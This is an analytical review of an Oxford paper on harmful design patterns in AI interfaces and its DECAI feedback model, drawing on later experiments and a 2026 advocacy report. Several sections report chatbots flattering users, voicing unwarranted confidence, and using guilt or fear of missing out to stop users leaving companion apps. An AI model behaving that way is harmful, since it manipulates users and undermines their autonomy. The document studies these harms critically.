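# Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia on harms from design patterns in AI interfaces

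## What the paper is and the ideas it starts from

The interface of an AI system is everything through which a person gives the system input and receives its output, such as the text box, the buttons, the scrolling feed and the dots that suggest somebody is typing. The model is the part that computes the output. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (April 2024), Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that people who test AI systems for harm examine the model and tend to overlook the interface. They review 27 studies, sort harmful interface designs into four categories, and propose DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems), a model for tracing how a design affects someone who uses an AI system repeatedly.

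They posted the paper as a preprint on 17 April and revised it on 20 May. On 12 May they presented a shorter version, *Evaluating Harms from Design Patterns in AI Interfaces*, at HEAL, a workshop of the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The short version omits the literature review and the case study on video feeds, keeping only the case study on chatbots. In *Human-centered Evaluation and Auditing of Language Models* (2024), HEAL's organisers asked for two to six pages and declared all submissions non-archival, so presenting there did not count as conference publication. No journal or full conference version seems to have followed, since Ibrahim's personal site, *Lujain Ibrahim*, updated in June 2026, lists the work only as a preprint presented at the workshop. The review of 27 studies therefore exists only in the preprint.

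Lujain Ibrahim studies how language models shape people's judgement, beliefs and relationships. Luc Rocher has shown the limits of the usual techniques for anonymising personal data and studies how humans and algorithms interact, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Luc Rocher*. Ana Valdivia works on biometric surveillance, algorithmic fairness and the supply chains behind AI, according to the institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy*.

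Ibrahim's work on the paper was funded by the Oxford Internet Institute's Dieter Schwarz Foundation programme and by the Mozilla Foundation. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation also funded the institute's project *Evaluating and Enhancing User Control in Human-AI Systems*, which ran from November 2023 to October 2024. Its researchers aimed to investigate how AI systems undermine users' control, propose practical ways to increase it, and study what those remedies would mean for society. The paper is mainly about how users lose control.

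### What the usual tests leave out

Most people agree that interfaces matter to the success of AI products. Scholars have credited TikTok's popularity to its vertical video format as well as its recommendation algorithm, partly because the format makes a bad recommendation less noticeable. Analysts of ChatGPT's rapid spread point to its plain, unobtrusive page. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that researchers pay less attention to interfaces when they study harm than when they study adoption.

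Ibrahim and colleagues give three examples of how AI systems are evaluated. Auditors checking a decision aid for bias change the model's inputs and observe how the outputs change. Researchers studying whether recommendation algorithms polarise viewers use fake accounts, known as sock puppets, to simulate different patterns of engagement, then analyse what the service recommends. Developers of safety benchmarks score whether a language model avoids generating undesirable text. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that all of this work is a critical indicator of harm, but object that it ignores the design of the interface through which most people use the system.

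The complaint applies less well to sock puppets than to benchmarks, because a fake account can visit the live service and show an auditor much of what a real visitor would see. But the method doesn't include a person who reacts to the screen. A script that plays every video to the end will do so whether or not the next video starts automatically, while autoplay may change how long a person keeps watching. In an adaptive system, the person's reaction also affects later outputs, because the interface collects the clicks and viewing times used to produce them.

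### Features, affordances and outcomes

Ibrahim and colleagues use the theory of affordance from design studies to describe how a screen influences a person. They distinguish between design features, affordances and outcomes. A button on a website is a design feature. Its affordance is the suggestion that one can click it. The outcome is what happens after the click, such as submitting a form or closing a window. The affordance links the feature to the outcome, and designers can change it without changing the button's function, for instance by making the button small and grey.

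In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, the sociologist Jenny Davis traces the term "affordance" to the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who studied how Second World War pilots interacted with their aircraft. He defined affordance as a relationship between an organism and its environment. Don Norman brought the idea into design in the 1980s, arguing that designers should communicate, through the object, how people ought to use it.

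Davis objects that later work tended to treat affordance as a yes-or-no matter and to assume that every user meets an object in the same way. Davis asks how a technology affords something, for whom and under what circumstances, rather than what it affords. The question of how came from a classroom. In an early sketch on the blog The Society Pages, a student asks how a privacy fence differs from a perimeter rope. Both keep people off the grass, but people can still step over the rope if they choose to.

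*Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) extended that sketch's list of verbs from four to six. Ibrahim and colleagues call these action intensities, meaning how strongly an object pushes a user toward or away from an action. Saying that an object demands or refuses something is shorthand, since Davis and Chouinard trace every demand or refusal to the people who designed the object.

| Action intensity | Strength, as Ibrahim and colleagues rank it | Meaning, after Davis and Chouinard | Example from Davis and Chouinard |
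|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Strongest push for an action | One path seems inevitable | Facebook's sign-up form, which would not proceed until the user chose a gender |
| Encourage | Moderate promotion | The design favours one line of action over others | "Like" and "Share" buttons |
| Request | Mild suggestion | A push that leaves room to diverge | A speed bump |
| Allow | Neutral permission | The action is open, and the design is indifferent to it | Snapchat's choice of picture filters |
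| Discourage | Moderate dissuasion | The action takes concerted effort | Tinder's 500-character biographies, an obstacle to careful choice |
| Refuse | Strongest opposition | The action seems impossible | A car that will not lock with the engine on and the key in the ignition |

Ibrahim and colleagues simplify Davis and Chouinard's theory by putting its six verbs on one scale. In the original theory, "request" and "demand" describe pressure that the object places on the user, "encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe how the object responds to something the user already wants to do, and "allow" covers both. The single scale merges these two directions and ranks encouragement above a request, an order that the older theory does not supply. This matters little for a rough description, but it would matter to an experimenter who wanted to measure whether a design had moved from one intensity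 to the next, especially because Davis and Chouinard regard the boundaries between the verbs as porous.

The other half of the theory concerns the user. Davis and Chouinard name three conditions: perception (whether a person knows that a function exists), dexterity (whether the person can operate it), and cultural and institutional legitimacy (whether society supports that person in using it). Stairs allow most people to reach the next floor but refuse a wheelchair user. A car affords driving much more to someone with a licence than to someone without one. Davis and Chouinard take an example of perception from their own experience. Gmail had long let people take back a sent message, but the setting was several clicks deep and neither of them knew about it, so for them the service refused an action that it allowed to others.

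The email case is directly relevant to AI interfaces. Ibrahim and colleagues write that TikTok viewers who want to mark a video as "not interested" must press "share" or hold a finger on the screen. They classify this design as one that discourages the signal, but they also hypothesise that most users cannot find the button. For those users, the design would count as a refusal under the older theory. The example also fits poorly with the paper's definition of affordance, which is based on what a system communicates to users, because a button that nobody notices communicates nothing. Davis's broader definition, how features affect what a technology does for and with people, covers hidden controls.

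Ibrahim and colleagues keep the idea that conditions vary, but their own list covers the individual's abilities, knowledge and emotional state, and the immediate context of use. They drop legitimacy as a separate heading. An evaluator using the list would probably notice that a teenager lacks medical knowledge, but might miss that a clinic has told its staff to follow the AI's advice.

### Dark patterns and choice architecture

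Every object, good or bad, has affordances. To describe harmful influence, Ibrahim and colleagues draw on research on dark patterns, a term coined by the designer Harry Brignull. They describe these as digital designs that steer users into often detrimental actions they would not necessarily take otherwise. In *Dark Patterns*, Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020) include the motive, defining dark patterns as designs that benefit an online service by leading users into decisions they might not otherwise make. Among their examples, TurboTax hid the free tax-filing programme that the US government required it to offer to people on low incomes, and Facebook asked for phone numbers to secure accounts and then used the numbers to target advertisements.

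A single button can influence a user's decision through what designers call choice architecture, the way an interface arranges, presents and frames options so that some stand out. Ibrahim and colleagues take this idea from Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, whose *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed the field and found no consistent definition of a dark pattern, only a set of related concerns. Choice architecture is not harmful in itself. Slides from ACM (2023) mention the "nudges" of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, which steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Employers who enrol staff in a retirement plan by default raise participation because most people leave defaults alone. A service that switches on data collection by default relies on the same inertia.

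Steering alone, then, is not enough to make a design dark, so researchers need a further test. They need it more as the concept spreads to chatbots. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, applies the label to practices such as exploiting a chatbot's memory of the user and creating a false emotional connection, which are quite different from concealing a tax form.

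### Harm by outcome

Ibrahim and colleagues call a design feature harmful when it makes it easier for people to act in ways that hurt them, whether immediately or years later. They add that any feature with a negative impact should count as a harmful design, whatever its designer intended. They set intent aside because they are interested in the outcomes of interactions, and because intentions are subjective and hard to discern. They take the second point from Di Geronimo and colleagues' work on mobile apps.

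The appeal to outcomes mostly restates the choice. The difficulty of knowing intentions is a better argument, because an outside auditor can observe what people do on a page but can seldom find out what its designers discussed. This argument is stronger for AI because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper, feedback between a user and an adaptive system shapes outcomes without further involvement from developers. In some cases, then, there may be no relevant intention to find.

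The authors' example of an explanation added for fairness shows both the appeal of their definition and its gaps. Some decision aids display reasons for a prediction so that the official reading it can catch mistakes. Research they cite found that the way an interface presents these explanations can lead decision-makers to place unwarranted trust in biased predictions. Judging the design by its outcome rather than its designers' intentions catches this problem, which seems right. But the user here is the official, so a definition confined to actions "detrimental to users", read literally, leaves out the person harmed, who may be a defendant or a loan applicant who never sees the screen.

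The same example raises the question of a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials wrongly follow a biased prediction in 50 cases out of 100 when the screen gives no explanation, in 60 when it gives a one-line explanation, and in 40 when it gives a full one, and that officials working without AI make the same wrong decision in 30. The full explanation reduces harm compared with a bare prediction, but officials still make ten more errors with it than they would without AI. Whether the full explanation is a harmful feature depends on the comparison, and the definition doesn't specify one. Research on dark patterns does, by referring to actions that users would not otherwise take. Ibrahim and colleagues use that phrase for dark patterns but leave it out of their definition of harm.

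A feature that helps most people and hurts a few poses another difficulty. Human-like chatbots are a plausible case: the Social Science Research Council's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a notice of the CDT report, mentions reduced loneliness among the possible benefits of chatbots and emotional dependence among the risks. A feature harms a user when that user's welfare is lower with it than with a baseline design. If 950 of 1,000 users each gain one unit of welfare and the other 50 each lose ten, the total is a gain of 450. If the 50 each lose twenty, the total is a loss of 50. An evaluator who adds up welfare would accept the feature in the first case and reject it in the second, while one who gives priority to the worst-off may reject it in both. Read literally, the paper counts the feature as harmful in both cases, and would do so even if only one user lost anything, a standard that few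 features of any popular product would meet.

Davis's theory partly solves this problem, because it lets an evaluator call a feature harmful for certain users in certain circumstances instead of harmful outright. In *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, Davis argues that features shape a technology's effects without determining them, which is a reason not to attribute harm to a button alone. Ibrahim and colleagues move in this direction when they ask evaluators to consider the user's condition and warn that children, elderly people and those with little technical knowledge may misunderstand AI systems more than others do. Their advice helps an evaluator decide which users to consider, but it gives no rule for weighing those users' losses against other people's gains.

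Ibrahim and colleagues also say that a deceptive design harms users' autonomy by tricking them into actions. An app might, for example, trick its users into saving money they are later glad to have. If only the later result counts, the trick is harmless. If the loss of autonomy is itself a harm, the evaluator must examine how the design influenced people as well as the result, and the definition of harm depends less on outcomes than it first appears to. The second reading fits the paper better, though it makes harm harder to measure.

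Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia acknowledge that the designs they criticise have benefits, for example that seamless interfaces can improve the user's experience. They set those benefits aside when they make minimising user harm the primary objective of DECAI. Taken alone, that objective could be met by a system that nobody uses. In practice, they offer DECAI for the early stages of an assessment, to generate hypotheses that researchers then test. A loose definition is defensible there, because a false alarm only leads to one more experiment. A company deciding whether to remove a feature, or a regulator deciding whether to ban it, would need to specify the replacement design and count what users would lose.

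## Four kinds of harmful design in AI interfaces

Ibrahim and colleagues drew their four kinds of harmful design from a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without trying to measure an effect. They searched the ACM Guide to the Computing Literature, which covers ACM's own publications and those of publishers such as IEEE and Springer, for items published between January 2000 and February 2024. Each item had to contain a term for the technology, such as "AI" or "chatbot", and a phrase for the design, such as "dark pattern", "persuasive design" or "evil interface". The search returned 295 records. After removing duplicates and reading the rest in full, they kept 17. They then added ten articles that they already knew or found elsewhere, for a total of 27.

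Twelve of the 27 studies concern recommendation systems in health, social media and streaming, and seven concern conversational systems. The other eight cover voice assistants, decision aids, a home robot and a few other systems, such as safety apps. For each study, Ibrahim and colleagues recorded what the design looked like, which actions it pushed users toward or away from, and what followed. They then grouped the results by theme but did not report how many studies support each theme.

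The search terms are the weakest part of the method. All eleven design phrases describe an interface as dark, unethical, evil, manipulative, persuasive or deceptive. None refers to explanations, human likeness or friction, the subjects of three of the four kinds. The search would have missed a study of how autoplay changes viewing time that used none of those phrases. The ten papers added outside the search, 37% of the corpus, may have filled some of the gaps, but another team could not repeat that step and would probably have added different papers. The four kinds are a sensible way to sort the papers a well-read group had collected by early 2024, but they are poor evidence that harmful designs fall into exactly four kinds.

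Eligible studies also had to discuss interfaces that lead people to act against their preferences or interests, so the corpus was unlikely to contain many cases in which a suspect feature did no harm. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave benefits out of their discussion because they consider these much better understood. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) asks how generative chatbots mitigate dark patterns as well as how they contribute to them. The best check on the scheme is experiments that could have found either harm or no harm, and several have appeared since 2024.

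### Traditional dark patterns

Researchers had described the tricks in this group before anyone applied them to AI. The clearest example in the review is ChatGPT's privacy setting in 2023. Zhang and colleagues found that people who wanted to keep their conversations out of future training had to either give up their chat history or find a request hidden in an FAQ page. None of the study's participants managed the second. The design discouraged opting out, and anyone who never found the page had to choose between keeping their chat history and keeping control over their private conversations.

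Researchers call this tactic obstruction. The review also covers nagging, such as phone notifications that pull people into "social situations" with a software agent, and streaming services that hide the time or count down to the next episode. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that many of these designs seem to help collect data, either by keeping people engaged or by obscuring privacy controls.

Three years later, the defaults still favour the company. CDT reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary chat. It gives training on users' conversations as a prominent example of a bad default in chatbots. It says that the setting to turn training off is often hard to find, and that Meta AI users cannot opt out at all. It also describes a researcher who switched off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work when the system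 deleted the whole history. That is one person's experience, so it is weaker evidence than a study in which every participant failed at the same task.

Dark patterns can also bring people to an AI system. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 interfaces over four months, choosing only software that had previously worked without generative AI. In the note-taking program Notion, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the conversation list, where users could not remove it, while other conversations moved down as they became inactive. On X, a user who wanted to stop the company training AI on personal data had to go through five steps. The examples came from the researchers' own software, their acquaintances and an open call on the social network Mastodon, so they show how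 companies push AI features but not how common the practice is. They widen the category beyond the 2024 review, in which the person affected is already using an AI system, because many of the people in these examples had opened a program to do something else.

### Anthropomorphism

Ibrahim and colleagues sort anthropomorphic cues by whether they occur in a system's appearance, in the "priming statements" that describe it to users, or in the language it produces. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that priming alone can change how people see a chatbot, even when the underlying model stays the same. For appearance, the review draws on Lacey and Caudwell's work on home robots. A cute robot seems powerless, which encourages its owner to trust it and grow fond of it, and that trust can keep the owner from noticing what data the robot collects. The harm is that people disclose things they did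 not mean to. Other studies in the review found that human likeness can instead produce unease or fear, so as of 2024 the literature did not support a simple rule that more humanlike systems earn more trust.

Language matters most in chatbots because text is most of what the user sees. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured 14 anthropomorphic behaviours in four models released in 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The behaviours fall into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states such as feelings, and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

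The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot had liked doing as a child, and adapted each to eight scenarios across friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, making 960 openings. Another language model played the user and continued each conversation for five turns, so every tested model produced 4,800 replies. Three other models judged the replies, and the researchers counted a behaviour as present when two of the three agreed. They counted first-person pronouns directly.

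All four models had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most frequent group of behaviours, followed by the use of first-person pronouns. Both these pronouns and validation of the user's feelings appeared in more than half of each model's replies. Friendship and life coaching produced the most human-like behaviour. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second turn or later, so a test with one question and one answer would miss them. After a reply with one of these behaviours, the next reply was also more likely to contain one.

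To test whether the counts matched people's impressions, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini prompted to show either many of these behaviours or few. On average, people rated the version with many behaviours 4 out of 5 for human likeness and the version with few 3.25. This is good evidence that such language makes a system seem human. The frequencies are a weaker guide to everyday use, because the opening questions were written to elicit the behaviour. The study also did not test whether people who saw the chatbot as human then trusted it more or told it more about themselves.

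Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested whether humanlike design increases trust. In the second of their two experiments, 2,400 people in six countries talked to a chatbot that varied in design and sociability. The more human design had a name, a human emoji, an informal style and uneven response times. The more sociable version showed more warmth and empathy and asked follow-up questions. Increasing both raised ratings of human likeness by 0.39 points and often raised engagement, but produced no general rise in trust, measured either with survey questions or with a game played for real incentives. Some choices that increased trust or engagement in one country reduced it in another.

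The effect on human likeness was uneven across countries. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' own breakdown, the most human-like version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although they describe the effect as reliable across countries. Their participants knew they were talking to an AI and kept to non-sensitive topics, so the experiment cannot settle how human-like design affects a lonely person who has used a companion app for months.

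A smaller study helps to explain why perceived human likeness and trust don't always rise together. For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students of about 20, each complete 18 interactions with a chatbot. For about half of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. On a seven-point scale, going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived human likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no significant effect on human likeness. For the other participants, the researchers varied empathy. When the chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings, people rated it as more human but no more trustworthy. When it seemed to understand those feelings, both ratings rose.

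The 2024 account of this kind of harm relies heavily on trust to explain how human-like cues lead to disclosure or bad advice, and that step now looks unreliable. Emotional pressure may depend less on trust, because a user can find it hard to leave a chatbot even if they don't believe its medical advice is sound. CDT cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. When people tried to end a conversation, the chatbot's reply appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out in 37% of cases, and such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

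### Explainability and transparency

A design can mislead users by leaving out an explanation, making it sound too certain or making it hard to find. In one study from the review, Brady and colleagues discuss how social media platforms may influence engagement by not labelling posts that an algorithm has recommended. The lack of a label discourages people from asking why they are seeing a post. Adding an explanation carries a different risk, because research on overreliance associates the presence of an explanation with a system seeming more capable, whatever the explanation contains. In both cases, the harm is that people misjudge what the system can do and how often it errs.

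The wording may also express more confidence than the model's output warrants, which encourages users to accept the output. In the layout, a designer can highlight some parts of an explanation and neglect others, or place the whole explanation several menus deep. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute these two layout tactics to Mucha and to Chromik, but they mismatch the names and reference numbers, so their text leaves unclear who described which tactic.

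In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) argue that the call to make systems explainable may conflict with the interests of those who have a stake in them, which could give them a motive to explain the systems badly. Many bad explanations have no such motive. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) separates dark patterns, which designers craft to trick people, from explanations that unintentionally cause misplaced trust or overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues group the two together because they define harm by its outcome. That is reasonable for finding problems, but the remedies differ. A company can fix an honest mistake by testing explanations on users, but it has little reason to run the test if it profits from the confusion.

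Recent evidence for this kind is thinner than for the others, and the nearest comes from chatbots. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a neutral reply and one containing a dark pattern. Participants readily noticed an overconfident tone, intrusive personal questions and agreement without grounds. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. A few recognised a manipulative reply but preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

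Overconfidence may therefore be easier to spot than the 2024 review implies. But participants had a neutral reply for comparison, which made it easier. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets only one answer, and may notice that it sounds confident without knowing whether the confidence is justified.

### Seamless design

Autoplay and infinite scroll remove the moments when a person might stop. Ibrahim and colleagues use Daniel Kahneman's terms to explain how such seamless designs encourage fast, automatic "system 1" thinking and discourage slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking. In the studies they reviewed, seamless design was linked to compulsive viewing and regret, and the controls that would restore some friction, such as a switch for autoplay, were limited and often buried in menus.

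Agan and colleagues audited Facebook's recommendation algorithm. As Ibrahim and colleagues report the study, people acting automatically can discriminate against members of other groups more than their explicit preferences suggest, and the algorithm can then discriminate too. This can also harm people who didn't make the hurried choices.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that slow thinking aligns more closely with people's true preferences. This is plausible for someone who regrets watching three hours of videos, but less so for someone who wanted to spend the evening that way. The claim also makes friction sound better than it is, because whether friction helps depends on which action it slows. ChatGPT's hidden opt-out, for example, was a problem because it had so much friction.

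An experiment with deliberately awkward chatbots shows the drawbacks of adding friction. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words under eight conditions: with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six altered chatbots. One altered chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the prompt contained. Another made users draft their own answer first. A third hid its reply unless the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid it unless the user kept reopening a 15-second window. The fifth gave one sentence at a time, and the sixth replied only with questions.

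All six altered versions increased users' workload, the time they took and their sense of owning the text compared with the ordinary chatbot. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice that with the version that demanded longer prompts. Their sense of ownership rose from 2 on a five-point scale to between 3 and 4.25. Most of the altered versions also helped people recall what they had written. The version that only asked questions helped most, raising the recall score from 0.38 to about 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

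These gains look smaller when compared with writing without AI. Unaided participants finished faster than they did with any of the six frictions, felt more ownership and recalled more, with a recall score of 0.88. For a short paragraph, then, writing without the chatbot was the simplest way to stay involved, though friction might help more on longer tasks. The study measured effort, ownership and memory, but not the quality of the writing. Some participants also got round the rules. One padded a prompt with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back in to reach the word count.

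OpenAI has added a mild friction to ChatGPT, a pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. CDT criticises its layout. The "Keep chatting" button is large and black, while the option to end the session is small plain text reading "This was helpful", which does not make its function clear. The pop-up belongs to the fourth kind because of its purpose, but also to the first because its layout encourages the user to continue.

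### The 37 patterns of 2026

CDT built its list in the opposite direction from the 2024 review. Its researchers started with existing taxonomies of dark patterns from many technologies, kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots, looked for examples, and then grouped the resulting 37 patterns into five areas.

| CDT's area | Patterns | Examples | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Default sharing; accounts that are difficult to delete | Traditional dark patterns |
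| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Hallucinations; selective framing; bad defaults | Spread across all four, with hallucinations outside them |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Infinite scroll; gamification | Seamless design and traditional dark patterns |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | Cuteness; playacting; sycophancy | Anthropomorphism, with sycophancy a poor fit |
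| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | 9 | Bait and switch; disguised advertisements | Traditional dark patterns |

Most of the list fits into the four kinds, partly because "traditional dark patterns" is broad enough to include almost any older trick. But they barely cover money. CDT describes Replika sending a user blurred "romantic selfies" that could be opened only with a paid upgrade, which combines a sales trick with an anthropomorphic cue. An evaluator using only the four kinds would have to put this case under one or split it between two.

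Sycophancy is the more serious omission. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded articles about AI-driven deception and manipulation unrelated to interface design. That rule suits chatbots less well than video feeds, where the buttons are separate from the videos. A chatbot's sentences are both its content and the main part of its interface, so a habit of agreeing with the user can do harm with no button involved. So can hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The multi-turn test of 2025 partly closes this gap by measuring a model's wording over a whole conversation.

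CDT's list also has gaps. It covers only chatbots, which leaves out the recommendation systems that dominate the 2024 corpus, and it has no pattern for a missing or buried explanation of how a system reached its output. Some of its examples also stretch the term. When a user asked about furniture for a particular style of room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, as a human decorator would. CDT labels this "Privacy Zuckering", a name for getting people to share more than they intended. It lists ChatGPT's offer to interpret a medical report under "Safety Blackmail", although the chatbot advised the user to leave out names and ID numbers. Other entries are forecasts. CDT had no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and had not yet observed chatbots that charge people to keep their memories or history.

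CDT's scheme is more useful to designers in one respect, because it identifies some practices to avoid entirely, including playing on users' emotions and sneaking in purchases, and treats many others as harmful mainly in combination. The 2024 paper's four categories do not distinguish designs that are always objectionable from those that are objectionable only in some settings.

CDT also treats engagement as a separate area and lists emotional manipulation through "hyper-personalization" as a pattern. The 2024 scheme has no category for either engagement or personalisation. Several designs in the scheme produce engagement, including hidden clocks and countdown timers, which count as traditional dark patterns, and infinite scroll, which counts as seamless design. The boundary between these two categories is thin, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same study of streaming services for autoplay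 under both. Personalisation comes from the adaptive system behind the interface. An infinite feed scrolls the same way for everyone but shows each person content based on what they watched before.

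## The DECAI model of repeated use

A design that has little effect on someone on the first day may affect them a good deal after a month. About 25% of the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed mention long-term effects, mostly in brief references to habits, learning from rewards, or changes in how people think about an AI system as they use it. None examines these effects thoroughly, in theory or by experiment. Researchers could describe a design's immediate effects but could only speculate about later ones. Ibrahim and colleagues built DECAI to help researchers study those later effects.

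### A control loop with a person in it

The model borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating systems that change over time. The paper's example is home heating. A thermostat (the controller) turns a heating unit (the actuator) on or off, which changes the room's temperature (the process). A thermometer (the sensor) measures the new temperature, and the thermostat uses that reading to set the heating unit again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each setting depends on the result of the last one.

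| Part of the loop | Home heating | DECAI | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Thermostat | AI system | Recommendation algorithm |
| Actuator | Heating or cooling unit | The interface as display | The scrolling feed |
| Process | Room temperature | User | Viewer |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The interface as input device | Buttons and the record of viewing time |

The interface appears twice because it both shows output and collects input. Ibrahim and colleagues depart from the thermostat analogy by describing the AI system and the user as working together to minimise harm, rather than the AI controlling the user. They also limit the model to one person and one system, which leaves out harms that spread between people, such as misinformation.

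At the start, the AI system has only the preferences that the user has set, outside information such as cookies and location, or a default. It produces a first output from these, and three equations describe what follows. The first covers what the user sees:

`O_actuated = f_O(O, A(d1))`

Here `O` is the raw output, such as a list of recommended videos, and `d1` is a design feature that affects how the output appears, such as autoplay. `A(d1)` is that feature's affordance, which combines an action with an action intensity, as in "encourages watching another video". The function `f_O` turns the raw output into `O_actuated`, the version on the screen. The next equation covers what the system learns from the user:

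`I_sensed = f_I(I, A(d2))`

`I` is the user's input and `d2` is a feature at the point of collection, such as a "dislike" button, with its own affordance `A(d2)`. The function `f_I` produces `I_sensed`, the input that the interface passes on. If viewers dislike a video but cannot find the button, their dislike never reaches the algorithm. The last equation closes the loop:

`O(t+1) = f_AI(O(t), α · I_sensed(t))`

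The letter `t` stands for time, for example the day. `f_AI` is the rule that produces the AI system's next output from its latest output and latest input, and `α` sets how much that input counts. If `α` is zero, nothing the user does affects the next output. `C(user)` stands for the user's condition, such as technical skill or mood. `A(d,t)` is the affordance of a feature `d` at time `t`, so the same button or cue can influence the user more or less strongly over time.

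### From a hidden button to a hypothesis

Ibrahim and colleagues turn the loop into five stages of questions and apply them to a video feed watched by young people. In Stage 1, which covers the user's condition, they suggest that young viewers are emotionally impressionable and know little about many subjects, so these viewers may judge a video by how popular its source is.

In Stage 2, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia list the design features and their affordances. The output features are autoplay, infinite scroll and missing labels. The input features are suggested search terms, which encourage viewers to explore a topic further, and TikTok's buried "not interested" button, which discourages them from rejecting it. They choose the button for closer study.

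In stage 3, they hypothesise about its effects. Most young viewers cannot find the button, so they keep watching videos they may recognise as harmful. The algorithm counts viewing time as interest and recommends similar videos.

Stage 4 covers how the effect changes over time. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia distinguish reinforcing feedback, which amplifies a pattern, from optimising feedback, which brings the system back towards its objective. They ask when viewers whose feeds have filled with harmful content start looking for the button, and when infinite scroll goes from encouraging people to watch to demanding it. Stage 5 covers how often each part of the loop updates, since an interface may collect data more often than the algorithm uses it. Working this out takes inside knowledge of the system, and they don't attempt it in either of the paper's case studies.

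The other case study is about people who ask a chatbot for medical advice. They know little about medicine or language models, and the chatbot has a human-looking profile picture, a typing indicator and conversational language. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that these cues lead people to disclose their medical history and accept wrong answers. Over time, people might get used to the chatbot and see it as more mechanical, or its language might strengthen their impression that it is human-like.

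An example with an invented rule and numbers shows how much a button for flagging unwanted videos could matter. Suppose a harmful topic fills 10% of a feed, and each day the algorithm multiplies this share by 1 + 0.2(v − n), where v is the fraction of the topic's videos that the viewer watches passively and n is the fraction that the viewer flags as unwanted. In DECAI's terms, v − n is the sensed input and 0.2 is `α`.

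| Button | v | n | Daily multiplier | Share after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.156 | About 43% |
| Visible and often used | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 | About 6.6% |
| Visible but seldom used | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.12 | About 31% |

The algorithm is the same in every row, so an auditor who tested only the algorithm would miss the difference between them. The last row shows that making the button visible helps much less if people rarely press it. The rule works only for short periods, because with the hidden button the topic would exceed 100% of the feed on day 16.

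*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how TikTok's own algorithm responds to how users behave. The researchers trained an account to receive cooking videos, copied its viewing history to new accounts, and ran scripts that made the copies behave differently over the next 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped every video within two seconds, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not interested". The researchers could not statistically distinguish the last figure from the share in the feed of an account with no known interests.

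The button therefore works, and TikTok still hid it in 2026. But skipping alone cut the topic's share by nearly half, which weakens the paper's hypothesis that viewers who cannot find the button have no way to express disinterest. In 15 further runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, flagging reduced the topic's share more than skipping did in ten runs and by about the same amount in the other five.

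The effect of skipping often wore off once an account started watching again. The topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It returned less often after flagging. Kaplan and colleagues call the topic's return a relapse, but a good recommender should bring cooking back for someone who has regained an interest in it.

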